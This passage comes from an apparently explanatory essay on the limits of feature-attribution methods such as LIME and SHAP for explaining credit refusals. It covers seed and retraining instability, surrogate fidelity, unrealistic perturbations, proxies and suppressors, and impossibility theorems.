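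with a minimum of zero. Both quantities give the most weight to the most important features: the feature in second place counts half as much as the first, the third counts a third as much, and so on. A score of 1 means that the noise changed nothing. The table gives the average scores on German Credit for a random forest and three kinds of boosted trees.

| Model | CIES with SHAP | CIES with LIME |
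|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| CatBoost | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| LightGBM | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| XGBoost | 0.89 | 0.65 |

A score of 0.65 means LIME's weights typically changed by about 35%. LIME scored 0.80 to 0.83 on data about customers leaving a telecoms company, and 0.52 to 0.75 on data about staff leaving their jobs.

The experiment can't establish that LIME is more sensitive than SHAP to small changes in an application, because much of the gap between the columns could come from LIME's random sampling. LIME draws new perturbations for every explanation unless the user fixes the seed, and the paper mentions no fixed seed. For tree models, SHAP can calculate its values exactly, without random sampling. If the researchers kept LIME's default bins, most altered copies would have stayed in the same bins as the original, so LIME would have given them the same explanation apart from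 sampling noise.

A high CIES doesn't guarantee that the reasons will stay in the same order. If an explanation had only two features, with weights of −0.10 and −0.09, and noise made them swap weights, the CIES would still be 0.90. Averages also hide low scores for individual cases. When Văduva and colleagues balanced the staff data by adding synthetic examples of people who left, LightGBM was right 87% of the time, but the scores of its SHAP explanations ranged from 0 to 0.89.

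### A retrained model that predicts equally well

Lenders retrain their models regularly, and training usually involves some randomness. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models on the same 30,000 credit-card accounts from Taiwan, changing only the random seed. The models were almost equally good at identifying defaulters. Each had a 77.4% to 78.1% chance of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter.

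For each model, the researchers added up the absolute SHAP values of each feature over all accounts and ranked the 79 features. The rankings agreed closely overall, with a Kendall's W of 0.98, where 0 means the rankings have nothing in common and 1 means they are identical. The credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four. The latest bill was third in 56 models and the latest payment in 29. But the agreement was mostly at the two ends of the list. One feature from the middle, which recorded whether a customer was using revolving credit in August 2005, took 25 different ranks between 15th and 61st.

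Lin and Wang advise lenders to be careful about giving customers a reason whose rank is so unstable. However, they ranked features for whole models, and the top reasons for a single applicant could be more or less stable. A feature ranked 30th overall may well be the main reason for refusing one applicant.

Equally good models can rank features differently because correlated features carry much of the same information. If two features have a correlation of 0.8, one explains all but 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of the other's variance, so the second adds less information once a boosted-tree model has used the first. The feature used first gets most of the importance, and a different random seed may change which feature that is.

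Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this observation into a theorem, which they checked by computer in the proof language Lean. They consider rankings of features and three properties one might want from them:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that training might produce.
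- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

The theorem has one assumption, which the paper calls the Rashomon property. For any two features in the same correlated group, one possible model must give more weight to the first and another must give more weight to the second. If that holds, no ranking can have all three properties.

Two features from the paper's credit example, income and the ratio of debt to income, illustrate the proof. A complete ranking must put one above the other. Suppose it puts income first. If the ranking is also stable, income comes first for every model. But by assumption, some model gives more weight to the debt ratio, and a ranking faithful to that model must put the debt ratio first. This is a contradiction, and the same argument applies if the ranking puts the debt ratio first.

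The result is almost obvious, since one fixed list can't match two models that disagree. Caraker and colleagues argue that such disagreements are inevitable when training is random and the correlated features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them would leave the pattern in the data unchanged. Each time the lender retrains, either of two such features is equally likely to rank above the other.

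Real features are rarely interchangeable, and correlation alone doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumption. If income gets more weight than the debt ratio every time the lender retrains the model, the assumption fails for that pair and the theorem doesn't apply to it. The credit limit in the Taiwanese data comes close to this. Still, disagreement seems common in practice. Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

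A lender can still have two of the three properties. An ordinary ranking from one model is faithful and complete, but may change when the lender retrains. The lender can instead train many models and average their attributions, which gives a stable ranking in which interchangeable features tie. In simulations with correlated features, the order of a pair of features flipped between repetitions 16% to 19% of the time with one model and 3% to 4% of the time with an average over 25 models. Recomputing SHAP on resampled data for the same model did not reduce the flips, because the variation came from training. Another method, which ranked only pairs whose confidence intervals did not overlap, had even fewer flips but left almost half of the pairs unranked.

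The theorem concerns the overall importance of features, but the same argument applies to one person's attributions. If two equally accurate models would refuse the applicant for different main reasons, no single ranking of features is true of both. Averaging across models may not be the right answer for her, because it shows what models of this kind tend to do, and she was refused by one particular model. It also takes 25 times as much training. The average would matter to her mainly if she planned to apply again after the lender had retrained its model.

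### What a fixed seed does

The easiest way to make LIME repeatable is to fix its random seed, the number that determines which perturbations the computer generates. With the same seed, application and model, LIME draws the same 5,000 perturbations and returns the same weights, so the VSI and CSI would both be 100.

Fixing the seed does not remove the sampling error. In the earlier example, where the weights would settle at −0.10 and −0.09, about 16% of seeds put income first by mistake. If the lender chose one of those seeds, the applicant will get the wrong order every time she asks. She will also have less reason to suspect an error, because the two letters that might otherwise have contradicted each other will agree. If the lender resets the seed before each explanation, the same sampling error can also affect many applicants, because all those in the same bins get the same perturbations.

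A lender could try several random seeds and keep the one that gives the most convenient reasons, and the applicant would see only a single, consistent letter.

Fixing the seed is still good record-keeping, because it lets a regulator reproduce the exact explanation the lender sent. To find out whether that explanation depended on the seed, the regulator has to rerun LIME with different seeds, perhaps 20 times. If the top feature is sometimes the phone bill and sometimes income, 5,000 perturbations are too few to determine which matters more, and the lender should either draw more or tell the applicant that the two count about equally.

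## Whether the local model matches the model it explains

LIME's list of reasons can be wrong about the model even if a regulator reruns LIME with 20 different seeds and gets the same list every time.

Suppose a model uses only income and time in the current job. It gives people a 90% chance of repaying unless they are in the lowest quarter of past applicants on both features, in which case it gives them 30%. The applicant is in the lowest quarter for income, but her four years in the same job put her well above the lowest quarter on the other feature, so she would get 90% whatever she earned. Yet LIME, at its default settings, gives her low income a weight of −0.13.

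The weight comes from perturbations that change her time in the job. Some perturbations that keep her low income fall in the 30% group, which lowers the weighted average for low income to 77%. The perturbations with a higher income all score 90%. Drawing more perturbations wouldn't help, because the weight converges to the difference between these averages, −0.13.

Garreau and von Luxburg found this kind of error when they applied their formula for LIME's weights to models made of rectangular blocks, such as decision trees and random forests. A block's influence on the weights shrinks with the number of features on which it falls outside the applicant's bin, regardless of its distance from her. A distant block can therefore affect the weight of any feature on which it overlaps her bin, even if the model's output is constant around her. Such errors should be less visible in models with many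 features, because blocks overlap her bins less often.

### What a fidelity score measures

The obvious check is to measure fidelity. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measures the disagreement between a surrogate g and a model f as

D(g, f) = average of (g(z) − f(z))² over a stated set of inputs z

A disagreement of 0.01 means that the two typically differ by about 10 percentage points. Whether that is good depends on how much the model's output varies. If it only ranges from 0.70 to 0.72, a "surrogate" that always answers 0.71 has a disagreement of at most 0.0001 and explains nothing. Burger therefore also compares the surrogate with a simple reference predictor r:

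Target-Model Skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the model, 0 means the surrogate does no better than the reference, and a negative score means it does worse. R² works the same way, with the model's average output on the test inputs as the reference.

Both measures depend on which inputs z the tester chooses. To show how much, Burger trained a small neural network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points and picked 50 places where the network was almost exactly undecided. Around each place, Burger drew 3,000 random perturbations to fit a logistic surrogate, which outputs a probability and has a straight decision boundary, and another 4,500 to test it. The skill score's reference was a constant, the network's average output on the fitting perturbations.

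| Distance from the explained point | Share of test inputs | Squared disagreement | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.79 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.74 |

Close to the explained points, the surrogate was typically off by 33 percentage points. This error is hard to see in the score for the whole neighbourhood because so few of the test inputs were close. The pattern probably arises because the network is nearly certain far from the boundary, where a straight line puts most points on the correct side, while the curve of the real boundary matters for points near it.

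These were hard cases, since Burger chose points on the boundary, and the surrogates did not use LIME's kernel. But an applicant near a lender's threshold is also close to the boundary, and an accurate explanation is more useful to her than to someone the lender would refuse anyway. If the lender reports one fidelity score for the whole neighbourhood, that score may mostly measure how well the surrogate matches the model for people unlike her.

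### A neighbourhood that is too wide or too narrow

Tests of OptiLIME showed that a wide kernel lowers fidelity when the model is curved. A very narrow kernel also fails, because only perturbations in the applicant's own bins then count. These perturbations all have a 1 for every feature, so the surrogate has no variation to fit and can only return a constant. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe both problems in *Explaining the Explainer*, but their theory gave them no principled way to choose a width in between.

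They also showed that the choice of width can hide a feature. Their test model was 10x₁ − 10x₂, in which the two features matter equally. With a width of 1, LIME gave them weights of 11.4 and −4.1. With a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation.

That analysis used a simplified LIME that measures distance between the actual feature values. For the package's default distance, Garreau and von Luxburg later proved that the width has no effect on the weights for a linear model. The number of bins does affect them. When they explained the same linear model of ten features with five bins instead of four, every weight fell to nearly zero, because the case was now in the middle bin on each feature.

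For non-linear models, the width matters even with the default. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) trained a random forest on the German Credit data and explained its predictions with two widths. One was the median distance between pairs of cases, a common rule of thumb, and the other was half that. One in five weights changed sign between the two. Some of these weights may have been so close to zero that sampling noise alone could flip them. Still, a change of sign moves a feature from the reasons that hurt an applicant to the reasons that helped her, and she could not tell from the letter that the lender's choice of width had determined where the feature appeared.

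### A simple surrogate for a stepped model

LIME's surrogate gives each feature one fixed weight, so whatever width is used, it can't represent a feature that matters for some applicants and not for others. A lender's model might well contain such features, for example if it judges people with long credit histories mainly on past payments and people with short ones mainly on income.

Amoukou and Brunel built an artificial model of this kind. It has six independent features, each ranging from −1 to 1:

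output = x₁ + x₂ if x₆ ≤ 0

output = x₃ + x₄ if x₆ > 0

If x₆ is negative, changes of any size to x₃ and x₄ have no effect. A good explanation here should therefore rank x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and the unused x₅. The researchers counted how many of each method's top two features were correct, leaving out x₆ because it decides which formula applies.

LIME got 53% right, and SHAP, with exactly computed values, got 41%. Picking two of the five features at random would get 40%. A global method that gives every case the same importance scores got 50%, so LIME gained almost nothing by scoring each case separately. The features were uncorrelated, so correlation can't explain the poor results.

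A calculation with LIME's default kernel suggests why it did so poorly. With six features, perturbations on the same side of zero as the case's own x₆ carry only about 52% of the total weight. The model applies its other formula to the rest, so LIME is explaining a nearly even mixture of the two formulas. A reader who takes the weights as an account of this one prediction would be misled, though one could defend a weight on x₃ on the grounds that x₃ would matter if x₆ changed sign.

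Amoukou and Brunel's own method, R-LOCO, got 97%. It measures how much worse the predictions become without each feature, groups cases with similar patterns, and gives each case the average of its group. The test suited it because the artificial model consists of two separate groups. On a harder model with several interactions, R-LOCO got 67%, while LIME and SHAP both got 44%. R-LOCO also omits some of what an applicant would want to know, because everyone in a group gets the same scores, and these show how much a feature matters but not whether it helped or hurt.

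### Perturbations that resemble no real applicant

A surrogate also learns from the cases the explainer generates. If many of these are impossible, LIME may fit the model's outputs for them at the expense of realistic ones. The model's outputs for the impossible cases may also be erratic, because its training data included nothing like them.

Burger distinguishes unusual perturbations from impossible ones. The mean radius and mean perimeter of breast tumours are almost perfectly correlated. When Burger added independent random noise to them, 66% of the perturbations fell in regions with hardly any real tumours. Noise that preserved the correlation cut this to 12%. For radius and texture, which are weakly correlated, about 7% of perturbations were unusual with either kind of noise.

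Preserving correlations between features did not reduce the share of impossible cases. Burger took five numerical features from the Adult dataset, which contains US census records, and generated 5,000 perturbations for each of 250 people. With independent noise, 72.9% of the perturbations broke a physical constraint, compared with 73.2% with correlation-preserving noise. Most of these invalid perturbations had a negative capital gain or capital loss, which the dataset doesn't allow. If someone's capital gain and capital loss are both zero, symmetric noise makes each negative half the time, so at least one is negative in 75% of perturbations. Resampling from the 150 most similar real records broke no constraints.

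The 73% is not LIME's own error rate. When Burger ran LIME's generator with its bins turned off on six Adult features, none of them capital gains or losses, only 0.2% of the perturbations were physically impossible. With the default bins, LIME draws each number from within the range of the training data, so it wouldn't produce a negative capital gain if the data contained none. It could still combine individually possible values into an unlikely person.

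In a third experiment, Burger tested how much the choice of perturbations affects the explanation. The model was a random forest trained on the same six features: age, weekly hours, type of employer, marital status, occupation and family relationship. For each of 250 people, Burger fitted LIME's surrogate to several sets of 1,500 perturbations and compared the resulting explanations with a reference based on resampled records of similar people. The next table shows how often the top feature differed from the reference, how well the surrogate matched the forest on the 50 most similar people in separate test data, and how many perturbations an anomaly detector flagged.

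| Source of the perturbations | Top feature changed | Squared disagreement | Flagged as anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records (the reference) | – | 0.0064 | 4.2% |
| Real records, drawn again | 8.0% | 0.0064 | 4.2% |
| Real records with every feature shuffled separately | 20.4% | 0.0066 | 4.8% |
| LIME's own generator | 90.0% | 0.0172 | 35.9% |

The detector flagged 10.1% of real people in the test data, so LIME's 35.9% is about 3.6 times the normal rate, rather than the nine times that a comparison with the 4.2% might suggest.

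LIME's top feature differed from the reference explanation's nine times in ten, but nobody knows which feature really mattered most, and the reference explanation might be wrong too. The fidelity test also favoured the resampled records, since both they and the test cases came from real people similar to the person in question.

Burger cautions that the comparison does not isolate one cause, because LIME's generator differs from the others in both how widely it samples and how it constructs each case. However, shuffling the records also breaks the links between features, as LIME does, yet it changed the top feature far less often and barely affected the share of anomalies. Broken correlations were therefore probably not the main problem in this experiment. Sampling from the whole population, rather than from similar people, may have mattered more.

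Shuffling also changed the top feature in a fifth of cases but barely changed the disagreement. Two surrogates can therefore match a model about equally well and still give an applicant different main reasons, and she can't use a fidelity score to decide which to believe. People can also deliberately build a model so that explainers of this kind make it look harmless.

### Two recent repairs

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) proposes HF-LIME, which changes both the neighbourhood and the surrogate. HF-LIME draws perturbations only from a ball around the case, then fits a line that can bend. It builds this line from hinge functions, which are zero up to some value and rise steadily after it, so the estimate might climb with income up to $40,000 and then level off.

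The researchers tested HF-LIME on five datasets with three types of model and six widths. They measured the gap between surrogate and model (the square root of the average squared difference) on 50,000 new points inside the ball. On average, HF-LIME's gap was 65% smaller than LIME's. The gap was 47% smaller than LIME's for LEMON, an earlier method that samples from the same kind of ball but still fits a straight line. Most of the improvement therefore came from better sampling, and the rest from the bends.

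The results on a credit dataset with 15 features show that the benefit of the bends depends on the model. These are the gaps at LIME's default width, in percentage points:

| Model | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 65 | 32 | 31 |
| Random forest | 32 | 15 | 9 |

LIME's 65-point gap is strange, because a surrogate that always answered 50% could never be off by more than 50 points. The comparison probably exaggerates LIME's weakness, since the test points came from the ball on which LEMON and HF-LIME had trained, whereas LIME had trained on a different sample. At the narrowest width, the gaps for the neural network were only 3 points for LIME and 1 point for HF-LIME, but a model's output may hardly change in such a small area. Comparing each surrogate with a constant, as Burger does, would show how much of that accuracy is due to the output hardly changing.

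HF-LIME takes longer to fit and is harder to summarise. A bent line has no single slope, so Shrestha and colleagues combine the coefficients of all the pieces that involve a feature. This can discard the changes in slope that the bends captured. Suppose the estimate rises by 2 points per $1,000 of income between $30,000 and $40,000 and is flat elsewhere. One hinge function starts the rise with a coefficient of +2 and another stops it with −2. The coefficients add up to zero, even though income matters a great deal for someone earning $35,000. A lender could show the applicant the curve instead, but she would have to read a graph for each feature, and more complicated graphs where features interact.

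*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) still fits a linear surrogate, but to points near the model's decision boundary. Khadka, Lei and colleagues argue that if a case is far from the boundary, its neighbours may all get the same decision, and a surrogate fitted to them can match every decision without learning where the boundary is. ABLE takes 150 points close to the case. From each, it searches for a small change that reverses the model's decision, then for another that reverses it back. It fits a logistic regression to the resulting 150 pairs of points, which lie just on either side of the boundary.

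The evaluation covered four versions of ABLE, with different search methods, on six datasets and three kinds of neural network. The best version had an average R² of 0.91, against 0.50 for LIME. On credit-card defaults, the gap was wider for two of the three networks, with 0.98 against 0.41 and 0.95 against 0.39. For the third, TabNet, LIME did better than that version, with 0.83 against 0.76. A rival method beat every version of ABLE in only two of the 18 combinations of dataset and network, both with TabNet.

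However, Khadka and colleagues scored each method on its own neighbourhood. With each feature scaled to a standard deviation of 1, ABLE's test points were at most 0.2 from the case being explained. Two random borrowers in the credit-card data, which has 23 features, are typically almost 7 apart. LIME samples far more widely, so its surrogate was tested on a larger region, which is harder to fit. ABLE's R² fell only from 0.91 to 0.89 when the researchers widened the radius to 1.0, but that neighbourhood is still small compared with LIME's.

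The output is still a list of weights, so it is as easy to read as LIME's, but the weights now describe the nearest part of the boundary. That suits an applicant who wants to know what separates her from an approval, but is less useful for explaining why her estimate is 71%. Three of the four versions need access to the model's gradients, which an outside auditor may not have. The fourth needs only the model's outputs, and averaged 0.83. Explanations took 0.1 to about 4 seconds on average, depending on the version and the network, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for LIME.

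ABLE doesn't solve the problem of unrealistic perturbations either. It converts categories into numbers before it searches for the boundary, so some of the points that define the boundary may represent a borrower partway between "single" and "married".

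## Why a high weight does not show a cause

Suppose the lender's explanation is the same every time and matches the model closely. The applicant reads "income: −9 points" and starts looking for better-paid work. She has taken the number to describe a cause, but it could mean that her low income changed the model's estimate, that low income makes people default, or that a higher income would get her the loan. Any one of these can be true when the other two are false.

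| What she might want to know | What the weight tells her | What else she would need |
|---|---|---|
| What moved the model's estimate? | How the output changes on average over many altered applications | The model's output for the one change she has in mind |
| What makes borrowers default? | Which features the model uses to predict default | An experiment, or data plus assumptions about what causes what |
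| What could she change to get approved? | Which features count against her on average | The model's output after every change that her action would bring about |

A weight does not show how much changing a feature would change even the model's own estimate. The applicant's two problems had equal weights under models A and B, although she had to fix only one of them under model A and both under model B. The lender can find the effect of a particular change on the estimate by editing the application and rerunning the model, which requires no theory about borrowers.

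A feature's high weight does not show that it makes people default. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, point out that a feature can predict an outcome well because it stands in for a cause or is a consequence of the outcome, without being something anyone could usefully act on. A model can also give no weight to something that would change the outcome. A payment holiday might prevent many defaults, but if the lender has never offered one, its data cannot show the effect, and no model trained on them will give it any weight.

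Her options for getting approved depend partly on the model and partly on her life, because one action can change several inputs. Suppose an income of $31,000 would raise her estimate from 71% to 82% if nothing else changed. She gets that income by moving to a new employer, so her time in the job drops from four years to zero. That lowers her estimate by 3 points to 79%, and the lender refuses her again.

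### A harmless proxy

A proxy is a feature that is correlated with a cause but is not itself a cause. Suppose that only irregular income affects whether applicants default. Half of all applicants have an irregular income, and 30% of them default, compared with 10% of the others. Having a prepaid phone is then a proxy, because 90% of applicants with an irregular income have one, compared with 10% of the others.

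The lender records the type of phone but not whether income is regular. Among applicants with a prepaid phone, 90% have an irregular income, so their default rate is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 10% = 28%. For applicants with a phone contract, the same calculation gives 12%. A well-trained model therefore estimates a 72% chance of repayment for applicants with a prepaid phone and 88% for those with a contract. The average is 80%, so SHAP gives the prepaid phone a weight of −8 points.

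That weight accurately describes what moved the estimate. It is also a fair guide to getting approved, since switching to a contract raises an applicant's estimate from 72% to 88%, above the lender's 80% threshold. But the phone has no effect on whether she repays. If her income is irregular, her real chance of repaying is 70% both before and after the switch. She gets a loan that the lender would have refused if it had known the facts, and because only the decision has changed, she hasn't achieved recourse as Freiesleben and colleagues define it.

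Giving the lender ten times as much data would not lower the weight, because people with prepaid phones do default more often, and the extra data would only confirm that.

### A feature that corrects another

A feature can also get a large weight without being related to the outcome at all. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. They assume that the glucose reading G follows the equation

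G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. In their example 15% of patients have diabetes, and breakfasts average 60 grams with a standard deviation of 25. How much a patient ate has nothing to do with whether they have diabetes.

A patient has a reading of 135 and ate 100 grams. The table shows the probability of diabetes that the equation gives, depending on what the doctor knows.

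| What the doctor knows | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% |
| Breakfast only | 15% |
| Glucose reading only | 37% |
| Both | 0.3% |

The reading is suspicious on its own, but a breakfast of 100 grams explains it completely, because a healthy patient's expected reading after that breakfast is 85 + 40 = 125. The Shapley value of breakfast is about −18 points, the average of what it adds before the reading is known (0 points) and after (about −37 points). A patient who sees that number might conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

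Statisticians call a feature like this a suppressor, because it removes noise from another feature. Breakfast and diabetes are associated only among people with the same glucose reading, an effect known as collider bias. Both raise the reading, so if one of them accounts for it, the other becomes less likely.

The same thing could happen in lending. Suppose a wage payment temporarily adds $1,000 to everyone's bank balance, and a model awards one point for every $100 of balance. An accurate model would then subtract 10 points from anyone who had just been paid, to cancel the temporary increase. Unlike the prepaid phone, the payment doesn't predict default by itself, but an applicant could still get a letter that lists "recent wage payment: −10 points" among the reasons for refusing her.

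In a second simulated example, Martin and Haufe predicted diabetes from fasting glucose, average blood sugar and body mass index (BMI). On its own, a high BMI was associated with more diabetes, but its Shapley values were mostly negative. A reader who took the chart at face value would conclude that a high BMI lowers the risk of diabetes, when it is a well-known risk factor.

### Should a missing feature be set or inferred?

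Defenders of attributions can reply that none of this is an error, because the model does use the type of phone and the recent wage payment. They can add that the weights are meant only to describe the model, not to explain why people default. Researchers who accept this reply still disagree about what "describing the model" means for correlated features such as the type of phone.

The two sides favour different versions of SHAP. Both versions treat some of the applicant's features as unknown and fill them in with values from past applicants. The interventional version uses all past applicants, while the conditional version uses only those who share her known values.

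Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for calculating SHAP by intervention. They distinguish a feature of a person from the corresponding input to the program. Whatever the causal relations in the outside world, the inputs cause the output, and one can change an input while leaving the others alone. The interventional version of SHAP averages the effects of such changes. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by conditioning and used the interventional calculation as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional calculation is correct and should replace that definition, and they warn against attempts to "improve" SHAP by conditioning more accurately.

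The main example is a model with two inputs that are always equal in the data. The model outputs the first input and ignores the second. Attribution by conditioning splits the credit equally between the inputs, while attribution by intervention gives it all to the first.

The phone example has the same structure but a weaker correlation. Suppose the lender now records whether income is regular, and its new model uses only that. The model estimates 70% for irregular incomes and 90% for regular ones. Our applicant has an irregular income and a prepaid phone. If the program conditions on the phone first, her expected estimate falls from 80% to 72%, because most people with such phones have irregular incomes. Adding her income then lowers it to 70%. If income comes first, the estimate falls to 70% and the phone adds nothing. The phone's weight is the average of −8 and 0, or −4 points.

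The table compares this model with the earlier one, which used only the phone. The weights are in points.

| Model uses | Feature explained | Intervention | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular income only | Irregular income | −10 | −6 |
| Irregular income only | Prepaid phone | 0 | −4 |
| Phone only | Irregular income | 0 | −3.2 |
| Phone only | Prepaid phone | −8 | −4.8 |

Intervention shows which feature each model uses. Conditioning divides the weight between both features, so the two models look much more alike than they are. LIME samples each feature separately, so it acts like intervention here and would give the phone zero weight if the model didn't use it. But neither choice identifies the cause of default. Intervention gives the phone all the weight when the model uses it, and conditioning gives the phone some weight under either model.

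Conditioning also has defenders, because intervention can run the model on feature combinations that never occur, where its output may mean little. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) argues that this is a drawback when the goal is to find which features carry information about the prediction in the population the data came from. But it finds that two current packages that offer conditioning do not provide confidence intervals with established guarantees.

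Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice should depend on the purpose. They tested both versions on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, using a logistic regression that predicted default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and then reset up to ten of them to the average, one by one. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking.

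That result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional value of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the prediction changes when someone resets the feature to the average. Janzing and colleagues scored both versions against this quantity too, so their experiments have a similar weakness. The LendingClub test measured only the model's predictions, so it can't show whether borrowers who made such changes would default less.

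Conditioning worked better in Chen and colleagues' second test. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They then trained a lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 true causes because they gave some credit to correlated genes that the model had left out. This helps researchers decide which genes to test next in a laboratory. A refused applicant can't run those tests, and would be told that a feature the model ignored was a reason for the refusal.

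Conditioning can also give weight to a feature that was never an input. When Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, BMI still received some of the credit because it correlates with the inputs. They suggest using this effect to detect when a model has reconstructed, from other features, a sensitive trait that its developers excluded.

The interventional version therefore seems the better choice for a refusal letter. It will still list the recent wage payment because the model uses that feature.

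### What the impossibility theorems cover

In their reply, the defenders assume that a weight at least gives some information about how the model behaves. Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that even this assumption can be false. Their theorems cover attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its weights add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output. It is linear if the weights for a sum of models are the sums of their separate weights. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients is a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slope along a path from a baseline to the case.

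A simple example shows why completeness causes trouble. Two models use only income. Both estimate 71% for our applicant and average 80% over all applicants, so any complete method gives her income a weight of −9 under either model. But they treat other incomes differently:

| | Estimate up to the cut-off | Estimate above it | Income cut-off | Share of applicants above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 71% | 82.25% | $25,000 | 80% |
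| Second model | 71% | 89% | $45,000 | 50% |

She earns $24,000. She would need slightly more than $1,000 extra to get the loan under the first model, and more than $21,000 extra under the second. The weight is the same in both cases because it depends only on her own estimate and the average, and the average can always be kept the same by changing how the model treats other people.

The theorems extend this to any yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour near a case, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise the estimate, and to any rule for answering it from the weights. Sensitivity is how often the rule gives yes when the true answer is yes, and specificity is how often it gives no when the true answer is no. Each is measured on the model for which it is lowest. If the class of possible models is rich enough, sensitivity and specificity can't add up to more than 1. Tossing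 a coin instead of using the weights gives 0.5 for each, which also adds up to 1.

A class of models is "rich enough", roughly, if it contains models that behave in opposite ways near the case but differ elsewhere so that their weights are equal. Functions made of many straight pieces can meet this condition, and neural networks easily do. Linear models don't, because their slope is the same everywhere. For example, if an applicant's income is below average and has a negative SHAP value in a linear model, a higher income must raise the estimate.

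These worst-case results prove that nobody can rely on the weights without knowing more about the model, but not that the weights mislead in most cases or for the models that lenders use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises the finding as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is broader than what Bilodeau and colleagues proved. Their result also differs from Caraker and colleagues' theorem, which concerns disagreement among several models, because the problem they describe can arise with just one.

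The theorems do not cover LIME because its weights need not add up to any particular total, so Bilodeau and colleagues could only test it empirically. On tabular data, including a credit dataset, it sometimes beat guessing. But LIME's default bins mean that it can also give the same weights to models that respond differently to a feature near the applicant's value. Two models that use only income get identical weights, apart from sampling noise, if their average estimates are the same in every income bin, even if one model's estimate rises with income inside the applicant's bin and the other's falls.

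*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a separate impossibility result for much simpler functions, with only one group of correlated features, and proposes weighting groups of features instead. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting with the exact question and querying the model directly. For the two models in the table, a lender could rerun the application at $25,000, $26,000 and so on until the decision changed. For one feature, this takes a few dozen runs, far fewer than LIME's default of 5,000. Checking combinations of many features takes longer, so the lender would have to decide which changes are realistic.

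### Attributions tested against measured effects

If LIME and SHAP both put the same feature first, that agreement does not by itself confirm either result. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compares several attribution methods with one another and with the measured effects of interventions. The experiments use GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model in which researchers can change an internal feature and see what happens.

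The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can hope to interpret one at a time. They then trained two small classifiers, called probes, to tell from these features whether a film review was positive or negative. One probe was linear and the other was a neural network. They used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method to explain the probes' outputs. To measure real effects, they raised the features one at a time and recorded how much this shifted the language model's preference between the words "wonderful" and "awful".

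The next table gives rank correlations for the neural-network probe across 116 features. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

| Method | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Simpler gradient method | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The three methods agreed with one another much better than this, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. After correction for the number of tests, the first two correlations with size remained statistically significant, but none of the correlations with direction did. The methods therefore did not reliably indicate whether raising a feature would make the model's output more positive or more negative.

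Explanations of single sentences, which are closer to what an applicant gets, did little better. Among features active in the sentence, SHAP's average correlation with the direction of the effect was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network. Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't 79% of the time. When they deleted the only emotional word, it did so 52% of the time. Guessing would give 50% in either case.

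SHAP may have described the probes correctly despite the low correlations. It explained a probe, while the researchers measured effects in the language model, and the probe may have used features that predicted sentiment without affecting the model's choice of words. Similarly, the prepaid phone changes the lender's estimate without changing the borrower's behaviour, and every method that describes the estimate correctly will give the phone weight. The test involved one small model, one layer and one task, so the exact correlations may not apply to credit. But it shows that methods can agree because they explain the same predictor, in which case their agreement is not evidence about causes outside that predictor.

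### Repairs that add causal assumptions

Several researchers have tried to make the weights reflect causes. Martin and Haufe's correction for suppressors, cc-Shapley, changes how the calculation treats the other features. An ordinary conditional Shapley value measures what breakfast adds once the doctor has *observed* the glucose reading, while cc-Shapley measures what it adds if someone has *set* the reading by hand. A reading set by hand depends on neither breakfast nor diabetes, so breakfast then carries no information about the disease and gets a weight of zero.

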